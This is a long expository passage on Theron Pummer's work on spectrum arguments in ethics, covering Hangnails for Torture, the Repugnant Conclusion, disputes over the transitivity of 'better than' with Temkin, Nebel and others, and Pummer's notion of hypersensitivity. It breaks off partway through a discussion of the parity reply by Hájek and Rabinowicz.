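# Theron Pummer on spectrum arguments, hypersensitivity and aggregation

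## How a spectrum argument works

Spectrum arguments in moral philosophy proceed by many small steps, each plausible on its own, from a claim that almost everyone accepts to one that most people reject. Each step trades a slight loss in one respect for a large gain in another. For instance, the lives in a population become a little worse, but there are many more of them. Some philosophers call these continuum arguments, though Chang notes in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* that they don't need a continuum in the strict mathematical sense.

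Theron Pummer, a professor at the University of St Andrews, published papers on spectrum arguments from 2013 to 2022. He holds that these arguments give little reason to doubt that "better than" is transitive, and that rejecting a step partway through one makes value depend absurdly on tiny differences. In 2023 he told the American Philosophical Association's blog, in its *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, that his next book, to be titled *Hypersensitive Ethics: Much Ado About Nearly Nothing*, would develop these ideas.

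### Hangnails for Torture

The pain version compares episodes of pain that differ only in intensity and duration. We are to imagine that the life containing each episode has nothing else in it that is good or bad. In Pummer's formulation the argument has three premises:

- Finite Spectrum: there is a finite series of pain intensities that starts at torture, ends at the very mild pain of an annoying hangnail, and has only slight differences between neighbours.
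- Tradeoffs: for any number of years at one intensity, there is some much larger number of years at a slightly lower intensity that would be worse.
- Transitivity: when one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is also better than the third.

A "slight" difference is one that a person can barely perceive, no greater than the difference between no pain and a hangnail. Transitivity also applies to "worse than", since A is worse than B exactly when B is better than A.

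The pain intensities run from X₁, which is torture, down to Xₖ, which is the pain of a hangnail. Tradeoffs implies that some number of years at X₂ is worse than two years at X₁. Whatever that number is, Tradeoffs also implies that some larger number of years at X₃ is worse still. After k − 1 applications, the series reaches an enormous but finite number of years at Xₖ. Each episode is worse than the one before it, so by Transitivity the last is worse than the first. Enough very mild pain is therefore worse than two years of torture. Pummer calls this conclusion Hangnails for Torture, and most people find it very hard to believe.

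In 1998, Stuart Rachels gave a series of this kind with specific durations, which Carlson reproduces in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*. It starts with one year of excruciating agony, followed by 100 years of slightly milder pain, then 10,000 years of still milder pain. The duration grows a hundredfold at every step until the series ends with 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Larry Temkin's 1996 version, which he credits to Rachels, starts with two years of torture and only doubles the duration each time. Carlson finds the same pattern in a 1936 article by Roy Harrod, who did not use it to question transitivity.

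### Ten billion people and the Repugnant Conclusion

The most famous conclusion a spectrum argument can reach comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The conclusion is that, however excellent the lives of ten billion or more people may be, we can imagine a far larger population that would be better, other things being equal, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living" (quoted in Ryberg 2019, *Repugnant Conclusion*).

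One example uses a scale of well-being on which 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, 1 is a life barely worth living and 100 is an excellent life. The spectrum begins with ten billion people at level 100. Each step lowers everyone's level by 1 and multiplies the population by ten.

| Step | Well-being level | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10¹⁰ |
| 1 | 99 | 10¹¹ |
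| 2 | 98 | 10¹² |
| 50 | 50 | 10⁶⁰ |
| 98 | 2 | 10¹⁰⁸ |
| 99 | 1 | 10¹⁰⁹ |

Most people who look at the first step alone think that moving from ten billion people at level 100 to a hundred billion at level 99 is an improvement. If all ninety-nine steps are improvements, then by Transitivity, 10¹⁰⁹ people with lives barely worth living are better than the ten billion with excellent ones.

The factor of ten is only an illustration. Someone who thinks it too small at some step can use a thousand or a billion instead, and the series will still reach level 1 in ninety-nine steps. As Pummer points out in *Sorites on What Matters* (2022), the argument assumes that extra people with good lives make an outcome better in at least one way. Those who deny this will reject every step, though several of Parfit's other arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion do not need the assumption. The argument does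 not assume that the value of a population is the sum of the well-being in it. Spectrum arguments can also use other pairs of dimensions, such as the severity of a harm and the number of people who suffer it.

### Why "slight" must keep one meaning

The word "slight" appears in both Finite Spectrum and Tradeoffs, and it must mean the same size of difference in each. Suppose the steps in the population series are drops of 1, but extra people can make up only for drops of a tenth or less. Tradeoffs would then not apply to the series. Cutting the series into 990 steps of a tenth each would fix this, but the fix fails if the drop that extra people can make up for keeps shrinking as the level falls, with no smallest size.

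In *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*, Voorhoeve and Binmore (2003) built an objection on that possibility, comparing the Rachels–Temkin argument to Zeno's story of Achilles, who seems never to catch the tortoise because he must first cover an endless series of ever shorter stretches. Carlson replied by distinguishing two easily confused claims. The weaker claim is that for every pain there is some lower intensity, perhaps only minutely lower, at which a long enough pain would be worse. The stronger claim, the only one that takes the series all the way down, is that a single size of drop works whatever pain one starts from.

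A simple model shows why the weaker claim is not enough. In it, torture has intensity 100 and a hangnail has intensity 1. Any pain above 1, however brief, is worse than any amount of pain at 1 or below. Among pains above 1, badness is duration times the amount by which intensity exceeds 1. Among pains at 1 or below, it is duration times intensity. This ranking is transitive and satisfies the weaker claim everywhere. A pain of intensity 1.5 is worse than one of intensity 2 if it lasts more than twice as long, and the same holds for each further step, to 1.25, 1.125 and so on without end. But the series never reaches 1, and no number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture. The stronger claim is false in this model because any fixed drop in intensity, however small, takes some pains just above 1 to 1 or below, where no duration can compensate.

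Carlson thinks the flaw is merely technical, because Rachels and Temkin can adopt the stronger claim, which Carlson finds just as plausible as the weaker one. Carlson also argues that the objection needs infinitely many distinguishable intensities between torture and a hangnail, and human powers of discrimination are surely not that fine. This second point works well for pain but less well for populations, because nothing obvious ties levels of well-being to what anybody can perceive. Thomas (2016) disagrees with the first point in *Topics in Population Ethics*, suggesting that people's actual intuition is that more lives can make up for a *sufficiently* small loss of quality, and that the stronger principle may get its appeal from this weaker thought. Pummer's formulation addresses the logical difficulty by using one fixed meaning of "slight" in all the premises. Readers have to judge from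 the steps whether Tradeoffs is still compelling once the size is fixed.

### Four ways out

The argument is valid, so the options are to reject Transitivity, Tradeoffs or Finite Spectrum, or to accept the conclusion. Each of the four has defenders.

Rachels took the pain series as a counterexample to Transitivity. Temkin, now the philosopher most closely linked with rejecting the principle, is more guarded. In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), he called his earlier claims to have refuted it misleading at best, and in *Reply to Horta* (2014), he described himself as "open to rejecting" it. He thinks he has shown that several deeply held views cannot all be true, and he is reluctant to give up any of them, including Transitivity.

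Temkin thinks people judge different pairs in the series by different standards. One of his examples begins with a very long life containing two years of torture and 15 mosquito bites a month, and ends with a very long life containing no torture and 16 bites a month. When two neighbouring lives differ only slightly in the intensity of their pains, it seems right to add the pains up, so that the longer pain is worse. Adding up seems out of place when comparing the two ends, and no number of extra mosquito bites seems as bad as the torture. Temkin explains this by what he calls the Essentially Comparative View, on which the factors relevant to assessing an outcome can vary with the alternative it is compared to. If this view is right, a chain of verdicts about neighbours need not settle how the ends compare.

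Temkin was replying to Oscar Horta, who had suggested that the two standards contradict each other. Temkin answers that the two standards apply in different cases. By analogy, John may love Mary, and Mary may love Tim, without John loving Tim. The analogy shows that the pattern of judgments is consistent provided that "better than" is not transitive, as Temkin himself says, but it does not show that "better than" is like "loves" in this respect.

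How widely people share the pattern is also uncertain. In *Vaulting Intuition*, Voorhoeve (2013) knew of only one relevant study, in which a minority of respondents accepted both the limited adding-up and the limited refusal to add up that together produce the conflict. Voorhoeve also stresses a problem with giving up Transitivity. If the judgments run in a circle, every option is worse than some other option, so someone trying to avoid choosing the worse has nothing left to choose. Pummer keeps Transitivity because he thinks the remaining claims clash even without it.

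Those who reject Tradeoffs say that at some point in the series, no increase in duration or numbers can make the next case worse (with pain) or better (with populations) than the one before it. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) rejects Tradeoffs and defends a lexical view, on which enough lives of high quality are better than any number of lives that are much less good. Given Finite Spectrum and Transitivity, this implies that for at least one pair of neighbouring levels, say 63 and 62, there is a population at 63 that no population at 62, however large, surpasses. The population at 63 need not be better than every population at 62, since Parfit allows that such comparisons may be imprecise. Pummer objects that this gives a slight difference far too much power.

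Voorhoeve gives a psychological reason for distrusting the intuitions behind Tradeoffs. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* attributes the circular preferences in the pain series partly to similarity-based decision-making, a shortcut in which people ignore a dimension on which two options are nearly alike and decide by the one on which they plainly differ. Neighbouring pains are nearly alike in intensity but very different in duration, so the shortcut would favour the shorter pain at every step, whether or not it is better.

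Some philosophers accept the argument's conclusion. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, lists Torbjörn Tännsjö, Jesper Ryberg and Michael Huemer among those who do so for populations. A common thought among them is that people underrate a life barely worth living, and that the lives of affluent Westerners may be no better than that. Nebel replies that if affluent lives are only just above zero, slightly worse lives may fall just below it, and by parallel reasoning enough of those lives would be worse than billions of people being tortured for their entire lives. Raising the standard for a life worth living therefore makes the original conclusion easier to accept, but this negative counterpart harder. Other defenders distrust intuitions about such vast numbers altogether. Pummer leans the same way about pain. In the 2023 interview, he said that rejecting extreme sensitivity to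 slight differences supports the claim that, for any amount of intense pain, some amount of mild pain is worse.

### Rejecting Finite Spectrum

The remaining option is to deny that slight steps connect the top of the scale with the bottom. Thomas calls this premise Small Steps and uses an example to show that one can reject it and keep everything else. In the example, two things make a life good, love and money. Each is measured in whole units, and any amount of love outranks any amount of money. A life with one unit of love and no money is blissful, while a life with no love and a little money is drab. The population with more total love is better, and money matters only if the love is equal.

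If a slight difference is one unit of money, Tradeoffs holds, because two people with a unit of love each and slightly less money are better than one person with a unit of love and slightly more. Transitivity also holds. But no finite number of slight losses removes a unit of love, so the series cannot cross from blissful lives to drab ones, and no number of drab lives is better than a single blissful one. Thomas answers the objection that one unit of love is not much of a life by saying that love and money are only an illustration. The theory concerns the order of the levels, and there are infinitely many levels between the blissful life and the drab one, so the blissful level can be very high. Thomas does not endorse this theory, but he argues that denying Small Steps "would hardly be repugnant" and that whether to deny it depends on what well-being is like.

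Nebel suggests some goods that might have the required structure. A life might need to be meaningful or autonomous to count as excellent, and what matters may be whether it is sufficiently so. Or the important good might be a combination, such as close relationships together with accomplishment and the appreciation of beauty, so that a life with even the smallest share of this combination is already quite good. On these views, no excellent life differs only slightly in well-being from a drab one. Nebel concedes that the strategy depends on which theory of well-being is right. A hedonist who thinks that no pleasures or pains take lexical priority over others cannot use it, for example.

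Pummer addresses this option in a footnote. He believes, though he does not try to show it there, that we can replace Finite Spectrum with a claim about slight *natural* differences, meaning differences describable without evaluating anything, such as slightly less intense or shorter pleasure. For example, we could alter an excellent life one minor fact at a time, making a friendship slightly less close or a choice slightly less free. Even if well-being drops sharply at some point, the facts it depends on can still change only slightly at each step. The series would then consist of slight changes in these facts, and Tradeoffs would become the claim that enough extra people can always make up for such a change.

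Pummer's suggestion looks promising against the idea of a threshold. Nebel grants that people can be more or less autonomous and that lives can be more or less meaningful, which is the gradation Pummer needs. Someone who puts the threshold at "sufficiently autonomous" would have to say that a minute change in how free a person is can make a loss for which no number of further lives could compensate. The pain version is even harder to resist, because felt intensity is already a natural quantity and seems to vary by degrees. The suggestion would fail for any important good that is wholly present or wholly absent and does not depend on anything that varies by degrees. Pummer acknowledges this in the interview with the Blog of the APA, where he says that the reach of his argument depends partly on the metaphysical question of which natural differences come in slight degrees. He gives being a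 person as one of the cases to settle.

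## Pummer's defence of transitivity

Temkin's case against Transitivity depends on how plausible three other claims are together: Finite Spectrum, Tradeoffs and the denial of Hangnails for Torture. The three are inconsistent with Transitivity, so a strong reason to believe all three would be a strong reason to reject it. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, grants that each claim is plausible on its own, but objects that the three also conflict with two further claims that are very hard to deny. If so, at least one of the three is probably false even if "better than" is not transitive, and Temkin's argument loses most of its force.

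### Comparing two pains, and comparing each with a third

Suppose J is a long pain, and K is a slightly milder pain that lasts far longer. According to Tradeoffs, K is worse than J if it lasts long enough. Pummer thinks people accept this because they cannot believe that a barely perceptible drop in intensity matters so much that no extra duration could make up for it.

The same thought seems to apply when we compare J and K each with a fixed episode A. Suppose J is worse than A. K differs from J only in being slightly milder and much longer. It would be odd if extra duration could make K worse than J but no amount of it could make K worse than A.

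Pummer turns this thought into a premise, which he called Tradeoffs* in 2017 and Tolerance in his 2022 chapter. It applies to any three intensities X, Y and Z, where Y is slightly lower than X. If some number of years at X is worse than a given period at Z, then some number of years at Y is also worse than that period.

### Reaching the hangnail without Transitivity

Let the fixed episode A be two years of torture. Some longer period of torture, such as three years, is worse, a truism Pummer calls Sensitivity to Duration. Since X₁ is torture, some number of years at X₁ is worse than A. By Tolerance, some number of years at X₂ is also worse than A, and by Tolerance again, so is some number of years at X₃. After k − 1 applications of Tolerance, we get Hangnails for Torture, the claim that some number of years at Xₖ, the hangnail, is worse than A.

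| Level | Comparison in the original argument | Comparison in the new argument |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | (starting point: two years of torture) | Longer torture against two years of torture |
| X₂ | Years at X₂ against two years at X₁ | Years at X₂ against two years of torture |
| X₃ | Years at X₃ against the episode at X₂ | Years at X₃ against two years of torture |
| Xₖ | Years at Xₖ against the episode at Xₖ₋₁ | Years at Xₖ against two years of torture |

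In the original argument, each verdict is about a different pair of neighbours, and a verdict about the two ends follows only with Transitivity. A critic of Transitivity can therefore accept every verdict and still deny the conclusion. In the new argument, every verdict is already about two years of torture, so rejecting Transitivity does not help the critic avoid the conclusion.

### The two linking claims

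Temkin's argument does not use Tolerance, so his supporters might simply reject it. Pummer therefore connects the new premises to Tradeoffs, which they do accept, through two conditional claims:

- Duration Consistency: if Tradeoffs is true, then Sensitivity to Duration is true.
- Tradeoffs Consistency: if Tradeoffs is true, then Tolerance is true.

Duration Consistency is uncontroversial, because hardly anyone would deny that three years of torture are worse than two. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on Tradeoffs Consistency.

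An example shows what rejecting Tradeoffs Consistency would mean. Suppose a million years at X₄₀ are worse than two years of torture, but no number of years at X₄₁ is. If Hangnails for Torture is false, the series must contain a pair like this. By Tradeoffs, some number of years at X₄₁, perhaps a billion, is worse than the million years at X₄₀. The billion years are then worse than the million years, which are worse than two years of torture, but the billion years are not worse than the torture.

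The conflict with Temkin's three claims takes four steps to derive:

1. Assume Finite Spectrum, Tradeoffs and the denial of Hangnails for Torture.
2. From Tradeoffs and Duration Consistency, infer Sensitivity to Duration.
3. From Tradeoffs and Tradeoffs Consistency, infer Tolerance.
4. From Finite Spectrum, Sensitivity to Duration and Tolerance, infer Hangnails for Torture, which contradicts the assumption.

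The derivation does not use Transitivity, so anyone who accepts both linking claims has to give up at least one of Temkin's three claims, even if they reject Transitivity.

### Why this leaves only weak reason to reject Transitivity

Suppose three witnesses make statements that can all be true only if the station clock was wrong. If all three seem reliable, their statements are good evidence that it was. But suppose a clear video recording, which does not depend on the clock, is also incompatible with the three statements taken together. Then at least one witness is probably mistaken whether or not the clock was wrong, and the statements give little reason to doubt the clock. In Pummer's argument, Transitivity corresponds to the clock and the linking claims correspond to the recording.

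We can make the same point with probabilities. The probabilities of two incompatible claims cannot add up to more than 1, so someone who, setting Transitivity aside, is 90 per cent confident in the linking claims can be at most 10 per cent confident that Temkin's three claims are all true. Pummer thinks it reasonable to have some confidence that they are, so he says that the spectrum argument gives weak reason to reject Transitivity, rather than none.

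Pummer then needs only the premise that there is strong reason to accept Transitivity. The paper assumes this without arguing for it, and Temkin agrees. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) have since offered linguistic support for Transitivity by pointing out that it sounds like a contradiction to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad better than the dessert, but the soup is not better than the dessert. Temkin's reply to arguments of this kind is that even if the ordinary phrase "better than" is transitive as a matter of language, there may be an important normative relation that is not.

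### Is the link plausible only because Transitivity is?

Pummer accepts that his argument would be circular if the only reason to believe Tradeoffs Consistency came from Transitivity. There is some ground for suspicion, because Transitivity entails Tradeoffs Consistency. Suppose Tradeoffs is true and J is worse than A. By Tradeoffs, some K is worse than J, and by Transitivity, K is worse than A, as Tolerance requires. Pummer's 2022 chapter derives Tolerance this way, and only a footnote mentions the thought that Tradeoffs and Tolerance stand or fall together without Transitivity. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, also uses Transitivity to derive a very similar step premise about pleasures, but this is unproblematic because Thomas takes Transitivity for granted.

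Pummer replies that Tradeoffs Consistency does not entail Transitivity, since it covers only cases in which K is slightly milder than J and much longer, while Transitivity covers every case. This shows that Tradeoffs Consistency is the weaker claim, but not that it has independent support. Similarly, the claim that "better than" is transitive among soups does not entail that it is transitive in general, but nobody has a separate reason to believe the claim about soups.

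His other points do more to answer the objection. He finds the inference from "K is worse than J" and "J is worse than A" to "K is worse than A" especially compelling when J and K are very alike in intensity, and less so when K is much milder than J. If the appeal came entirely from Transitivity, it should be the same in both cases. He also thinks many people would still find the link very plausible if they came to doubt Transitivity. Finally, he says the intuition behind the link has "a 'treat like cases alike' feel to it" that the intuition behind Transitivity lacks.

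Pummer is reporting how things seem to him, and a critic may not share these impressions. But they fit the order in which he introduces the ideas. The thought that a slight drop in intensity cannot cancel just any amount of extra duration does not involve chains of comparisons, and it leads to Tolerance as naturally as to Tradeoffs.

People might be unable to feel the difference between J and K but able to feel how each differs from A, which could be a reason to treat the comparisons differently. If differences nobody can feel do not matter, duration would have nothing to make up for between J and K. Pummer rules out this reason by defining "slight" to cover only differences that people can perceive.

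### What if value is essentially comparative?

A different objection comes from Temkin's account of value. On what Temkin calls the Internal Aspects View, one thing is better than another if and only if it has more goodness, and how much goodness it has depends only on what it is like in itself. Pummer grants that this view would support both Transitivity and Tradeoffs Consistency. Someone who instead finds Temkin's contrasting Essentially Comparative View plausible may therefore doubt both principles. If duration can count for more in one comparison than in another, it may make K worse than J without making K worse than A.

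Pummer answers that Temkin still finds Transitivity plausible despite finding the Essentially Comparative View plausible. Otherwise, spectrum arguments would not puzzle Temkin, who could simply drop Transitivity. Pummer thinks Tradeoffs Consistency keeps its appeal in the same way. This is a fair reply to Temkin, but it shows only that Tradeoffs Consistency can keep some appeal for a person who takes the Essentially Comparative View seriously. The main argument requires Tradeoffs Consistency to be clearly more credible than Temkin's three claims taken together, and the Essentially Comparative View might reduce its appeal below that point.

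Philosophers also dispute whether Transitivity depends on the Internal Aspects View. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that value could depend on the alternatives without endangering Transitivity. Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, argues that the Internal Aspects View does not guarantee Transitivity, and cites Pummer's definition of the view among others. In one example, Muñoz scores three philosophers for depth, elegance and funniness. Dina gets 10, 0 and 1, Ellie gets 5, 2 and 0, and Fumi gets 0, 1 and 2. If whoever wins on most dimensions is better, Dina beats Ellie, Ellie beats Fumi and Fumi beats Dina, although nobody's scores change. Muñoz does not endorse this rule, which ignores how large the differences are. The example shows that the Internal Aspects View guarantees Transitivity only with an added assumption, such as that a single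 number can represent a thing's goodness. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, includes a similar assumption, but allows either a number or a range of numbers.

None of this undermines Pummer's reply, since he granted the entailment only for the sake of the objection. But it means a critic has two ways to doubt Tradeoffs Consistency. How much duration counts might vary with the comparison, or fixed values might combine in some complicated way.

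### How far "treat like cases alike" goes

The Essentially Comparative View can explain why comparing K with J is different from comparing K with A. J and K are almost equally intense, while K and torture may be far apart. But Tradeoffs Consistency also concerns the comparison of J with A. J and K are almost equally far from torture, so the same standard should apply when either is compared with A. If adding up years is appropriate at X₄₀ but not at X₄₁, the view still has an implausible jump, though in the standard for comparing the pains rather than in their value.

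A critic can, however, avoid the jump by making the change gradual. Suppose intensities run from 100 for torture to 1 for a hangnail, in steps of 1. How bad one pain is compared with another depends on the ratio of their intensities multiplied by the ratio of their durations. But when the milder pain lasts longer, its extra duration counts only up to a limit, which shrinks as the gap in intensity grows. If the gap is g, the milder pain counts as at most 100/g times as long as the other.

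Between neighbours, the limit is a hundredfold, which is always enough to make a much longer pain worse. Tradeoffs therefore holds all the way down the series. Against two years of torture, the results are different:

| Intensity of the milder pain | How bad it can be, relative to two years of torture |
|---|---|
| 51 | at most 104% |
| 50 | at most 100% |
| 49 | at most 96% |
| 1 (hangnail) | about 1% |

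Tolerance fails because some pain at intensity 51 is worse than two years of torture, while no pain at intensity 50 is. As Temkin's three claims require, Hangnails for Torture is false, longer torture is always worse, and Transitivity fails. Yet there is no sudden change between 51 and 50. Similar cases are treated similarly, and the results change gradually until they pass the point at which the milder pain stops being worse.

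This ranking has a serious drawback. At intensity 50, the limit is a factor of two, so four years and a trillion years are both exactly as bad as two years of torture. Other formulas could spread the effect over longer periods, but on any ranking of this kind, extra years must at some point stop mattering enough. That is very hard to believe of a pain half as intense as torture. But a committed critic of Hangnails for Torture has already accepted something similar about hangnails, and may be willing to accept that it takes effect gradually as pain becomes less intense.

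Tradeoffs Consistency thus has support independent of Transitivity, but only part of it comes from "treat like cases alike". That principle rules out sudden changes in how comparisons work. To rule out gradual ones, Pummer must also assume that extra duration never stops mattering, even in comparison with torture. Many people believe this, but it is close to what the two sides already disagree about.

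### Nebel's route through "good" and "bad"

Nebel (2018) reaches the same conclusion by a separate argument in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, using a series of 26 possible lives that contain both pleasure and pain. The first has one year of agony and about 100 million years of mild pleasure. At each step the pleasure becomes slightly more intense but lasts half as long, and the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long. The last life has three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild pain.

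The reasoning behind Tradeoffs implies that each life is worse than the one before. But people who think that no amount of mild pain is as bad as agony, and no amount of mild pleasure as good as ecstasy, should regard the first life as bad and the last as good. Nebel adds the Badness Principle, according to which anything worse than a bad thing is also bad. If the first life is bad, so is the second, and so on to the last, which was supposed to be good. Critics of Transitivity must give up the principle or deny that anything is good or bad, and Nebel finds both implausible.

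Nebel defends the principle partly by comparing "better" with other adjectives. If one person is tall and another is taller, the second is tall too, by the same standard. He also argues from desire. If we ought to want one outcome and to prefer a second to it, it seems impossible that we should not want the second. Temkin denies that every adjective behaves like "tall". He thinks a tiny change in how hair is spread over a head might decide whether the head is hairy, though it could not by itself decide whether one head is hairier than another. Nebel answers that whatever makes a head hairier should also count towards its being hairy.

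As Pummer notes, this answer is similar to his idea that duration should count in both kinds of comparison. The arguments are even more alike when Nebel considers critics who reject the Badness Principle. He points out that the reasons for thinking each life worse than the one before are also reasons for thinking it bad if the one before is bad. This is Tolerance with the standard for being bad in place of episode A.

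The arguments have different weak points. If a bad life is one that is worse than a neutral life, the Badness Principle is a special case of Transitivity, and a critic can say that it gets its appeal from Transitivity, as with Tradeoffs Consistency. Nebel uses evidence from language and desire to answer this objection. Pummer's argument doesn't use "good" or "bad", so it also applies to people who think that things are only ever better or worse than one another. Nebel's argument is harder to reject, because rejecting it may mean giving up the idea that years of agony are bad.

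### If the reasons balance differently

Some readers will still find Temkin's three claims more credible than the linking claims. Pummer's more modest conclusion for them is that, as long as there is significant reason to accept the linking claims, the reason to reject Transitivity is weaker than it would otherwise be. This could decide the question for someone unsure whether the case for Transitivity was stronger than the case against it.

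There are few direct replies to Pummer's argument. Temkin published his main answers to critics of *Rethinking the Good* in 2014 and 2015, before Pummer's paper, and does not seem to have responded to it since. In *Spectrum Arguments Are Incredible*, which PhilArchive lists as forthcoming, Michael Rabenberg asks the related question of whether there is something wrong with believing all the premises of a spectrum argument at once, which is separate from whether the argument is sound.

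Pummer does not claim to have answered every argument against Transitivity, or to have solved the puzzle. Those who keep Transitivity must still accept one of the other three solutions, and Pummer does not choose among them. He suggests only, in a footnote, that we should be open to accepting Hangnails for Torture as the least implausible.

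## Hypersensitivity: the cost of stopping partway

Someone who keeps Transitivity but denies Hangnails for Torture will usually reject Tradeoffs, and so hold that at some step no extra duration makes the milder pain worse than the more intense one. In 2017, Pummer distinguished two ways this could happen and argued that both are implausible.

### If extra duration counts for less and less

On the view Pummer calls Limited Sensitivity to Duration, the badness of a pain approaches a limit as the pain gets longer. Suppose torture has intensity 100, a hangnail has intensity 1, and the badness of t years at intensity i is i × t/(t + 100). Ten thousand years of torture then have a badness of just over 99, while no number of years at intensity 99 reaches a badness of 99, so Tradeoffs is false. Hangnails for Torture is false too, because two years of torture have a badness of almost 2 and no number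 of years with a hangnail reaches 1.

The trouble comes with very long pains. A million years of torture have a badness of about 99.99, so all the years after that add less than 0.01 between them. Pummer thinks it virtually undeniable that a vastly longer pain is vastly worse, and supports this with an example from Caspar Hare. Imagine having to choose between two gambles on a fair coin:

- Gamble A: on heads you die immediately, and on tails you are tortured for a million years and then die.
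- Gamble B: on heads you eat a candy bar and then die, and on tails you are tortured for far longer than a million years and then die.

Surely A is better if the torture in B is long enough. But if the candy bar is worth 0.01 on the scale above, B is better even if its torture lasts a trillion times as long. Other formulas would change the numbers, but any limit on badness has this result once the pain is long enough.

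Some philosophers defend such limits by arguing that people whose values have no limit can be led into sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Pummer thinks these arguments fail, for reasons that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne gave in 2004.

### If a slight difference outweighs any duration

Alternatively, extra duration might keep its full weight while a slight difference in intensity outweighs any amount of it. Pummer calls this Unlimited Sensitivity to Intensity and objects that it is fanatical about slight differences. On both this view and Limited Sensitivity to Duration, there is some slight difference in intensity that no difference in duration, however large, can offset. Pummer called this shared feature "hypersensitivity" in 2017.

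Parity gives a milder version of the same view. According to Chang, two things are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang finds it implausible that a finely graded series breaks at a single point. Instead, each item within some zone is on a par with the one before, and we may not know where the zone begins or ends. So a trillion years of a slightly milder pain may be on a par with one year of the more intense pain, rather than less bad. Pummer finds this only slightly less implausible, since the longer pain is still not worse, however long it lasts.

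### The general definition

In his 2022 chapter, Pummer widens the term beyond intensity and duration to cover any case in which a slight change in one kind of property radically changes another kind. Examples would be a person deserving hell rather than heaven merely because they had uttered one more mild obscenity, or one life being radically better than another merely because it contained one fewer stubbed toe.

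Many sharp cutoffs don't involve hypersensitivity, because hypersensitivity requires a slight difference to make a radical difference by itself. A collection of 99 grains lacks the property of having at least a hundred grains, but that difference simply consists in one grain, and the grain makes no further, larger difference. In some countries, a person can vote at 18 but not a day earlier. The day makes a large legal difference only together with a law that treats people on either side of the line differently. A feather that tips a balanced scale may knock over a long row of dominoes, but it does this by causing many other changes, which add up to a large one.

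### Deriving hypersensitivity for populations

Suppose someone stops the population series at level 50 by claiming that no number of people at level 49 is better than ten billion people at level 50. Pummer's derivation adds two premises:

- Slight Difference: two populations of the same size differ only slightly if everyone in one is at a slightly lower level than everyone in the other.
- More Is Radically Better: a radically larger number of people at the same positive level is radically better.

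We can then compare two larger populations with the original ten billion.

| Number of people | Well-being level | Compared with ten billion at level 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 50 | Radically better |
| 10²⁰ | 49 | Not better |

The first row follows from More Is Radically Better, and the second from the claim that stopped the series. By Slight Difference, the two populations in the table differ only slightly. A slight difference in well-being therefore cancels the whole improvement from adding almost 10²⁰ people. The derivation requires only that the population at level 49 is not better than the original, so it could be worse, exactly as good or on a par.

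An obvious objection is that 10²⁰ slight losses may add up to an enormous loss. Parfit similarly observed that a great deal of milk could be spread over bottles holding one drop each. Pummer agrees that Slight Difference is probably false for this reason, and replaces it with the much weaker premise that two populations differ only slightly if the only difference between them is that one person is at a slightly lower level in one of them.

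The repaired argument starts with ten billion people at level 50 and lowers them one at a time. Each step moves one person to level 49 and adds as many new people at 49 as it takes to make the outcome better. After ten billion steps, everyone is at level 49. If every step could be an improvement, Transitivity would imply that some number of people at 49 is better than the original ten billion. Anyone who denies this must say that at some step, no number of new people can make up for one person's drop from 50 to 49.

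Suppose this happens when four billion people are still at level 50 and a trillion are at level 49. If we increase the number at level 49 from a trillion to 10³⁰ and keep the four billion at level 50, the result is radically better. If we make the same increase but also lower one of the four billion to level 49, the result is not better at all. One person's slight loss makes the radical difference, so the objection about adding up losses no longer applies. The argument assumes that More Is Radically Better also holds for mixed populations, but it would be odd to accept the premise for uniform populations and reject it here.

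### Hypersensitivity by degrees

Words like "slight" and "radical" are vague, and a stubbed toe may seem slight in a whole life but not in a single moment. Pummer therefore also gives a definition that uses neither word. It compares two types of difference, B₁ and B₂, where a B₁-difference is no greater than a B₂-difference. There is some hypersensitivity if a single B₁-difference affects value at least as much as any number of B₂-differences could together. Hypersensitivity is greater the smaller a B₁-difference is relative to a B₂-difference, and the more the B₂-differences could affect value.

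In the repaired argument, B₁ is one person's drop from 50 to 49 and B₂ is the existence of an additional person at 49. To ensure that B₁ is the smaller difference, Pummer suggests choosing the steps so that each drop is no greater than the difference made by adding one person at the lowest positive level in the series. We can make the drops as small as we like, such as a hundredth of a level, and smaller drops make the hypersensitivity greater.

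Pummer says that any degree of hypersensitivity seems deeply puzzling, but low degrees may not be. Suppose extra good lives add less and less value, up to a limit. Once the population is large enough, one person's slight loss may outweigh any number of additional people, but only because those people would add almost no value. This counts as hypersensitivity under this definition, but it is alarming only if the additional people would add a great deal of value, so the force of the objection depends on More Is Radically Better.

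### The disputed premise and the negative version

Pummer acknowledges that this premise is controversial, since some philosophers deny that extra good lives make an outcome better at all. Parfit defended it by arguing that rejecting it leads to what he called the Absurd Conclusion. Roughly, if the value of good lives has a limit but the badness of suffering does not, a vast population in which almost everyone flourishes could be terrible overall because of the few who suffer. This is less clearly a problem for someone who also limits the badness of suffering.

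For those who still doubt the premise, Pummer suggests a version with lives that are bad for the people who live them. Its conclusion, the Negative Repugnant Conclusion, is that enough lives just below zero are worse than ten billion lives at a vastly lower level. Suppose someone avoids this conclusion by saying that no number of people at level −49 is worse than ten billion people at −50. Then 10²⁰ people at −50 are radically worse than ten billion at −50, but 10²⁰ people at −49 are not worse.

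The premise this time is that having radically more people at the same negative level is radically worse, which is much harder to deny. People who see no value in creating happy people usually still think it bad to create miserable ones. To escape the argument, they would have to say that after enough lives of suffering, adding vastly more would make little difference. That is the population version of Limited Sensitivity to Duration, and it seems just as hard to accept.

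### "Almost better"

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) give the most developed version of the parity reply in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*. They call two things incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. They begin by asking why, if many neighbouring populations are really incommensurable, as Parfit claims, people so consistently judge the larger one better, instead of being unsure or sometimes mistakenly judging the smaller one better.

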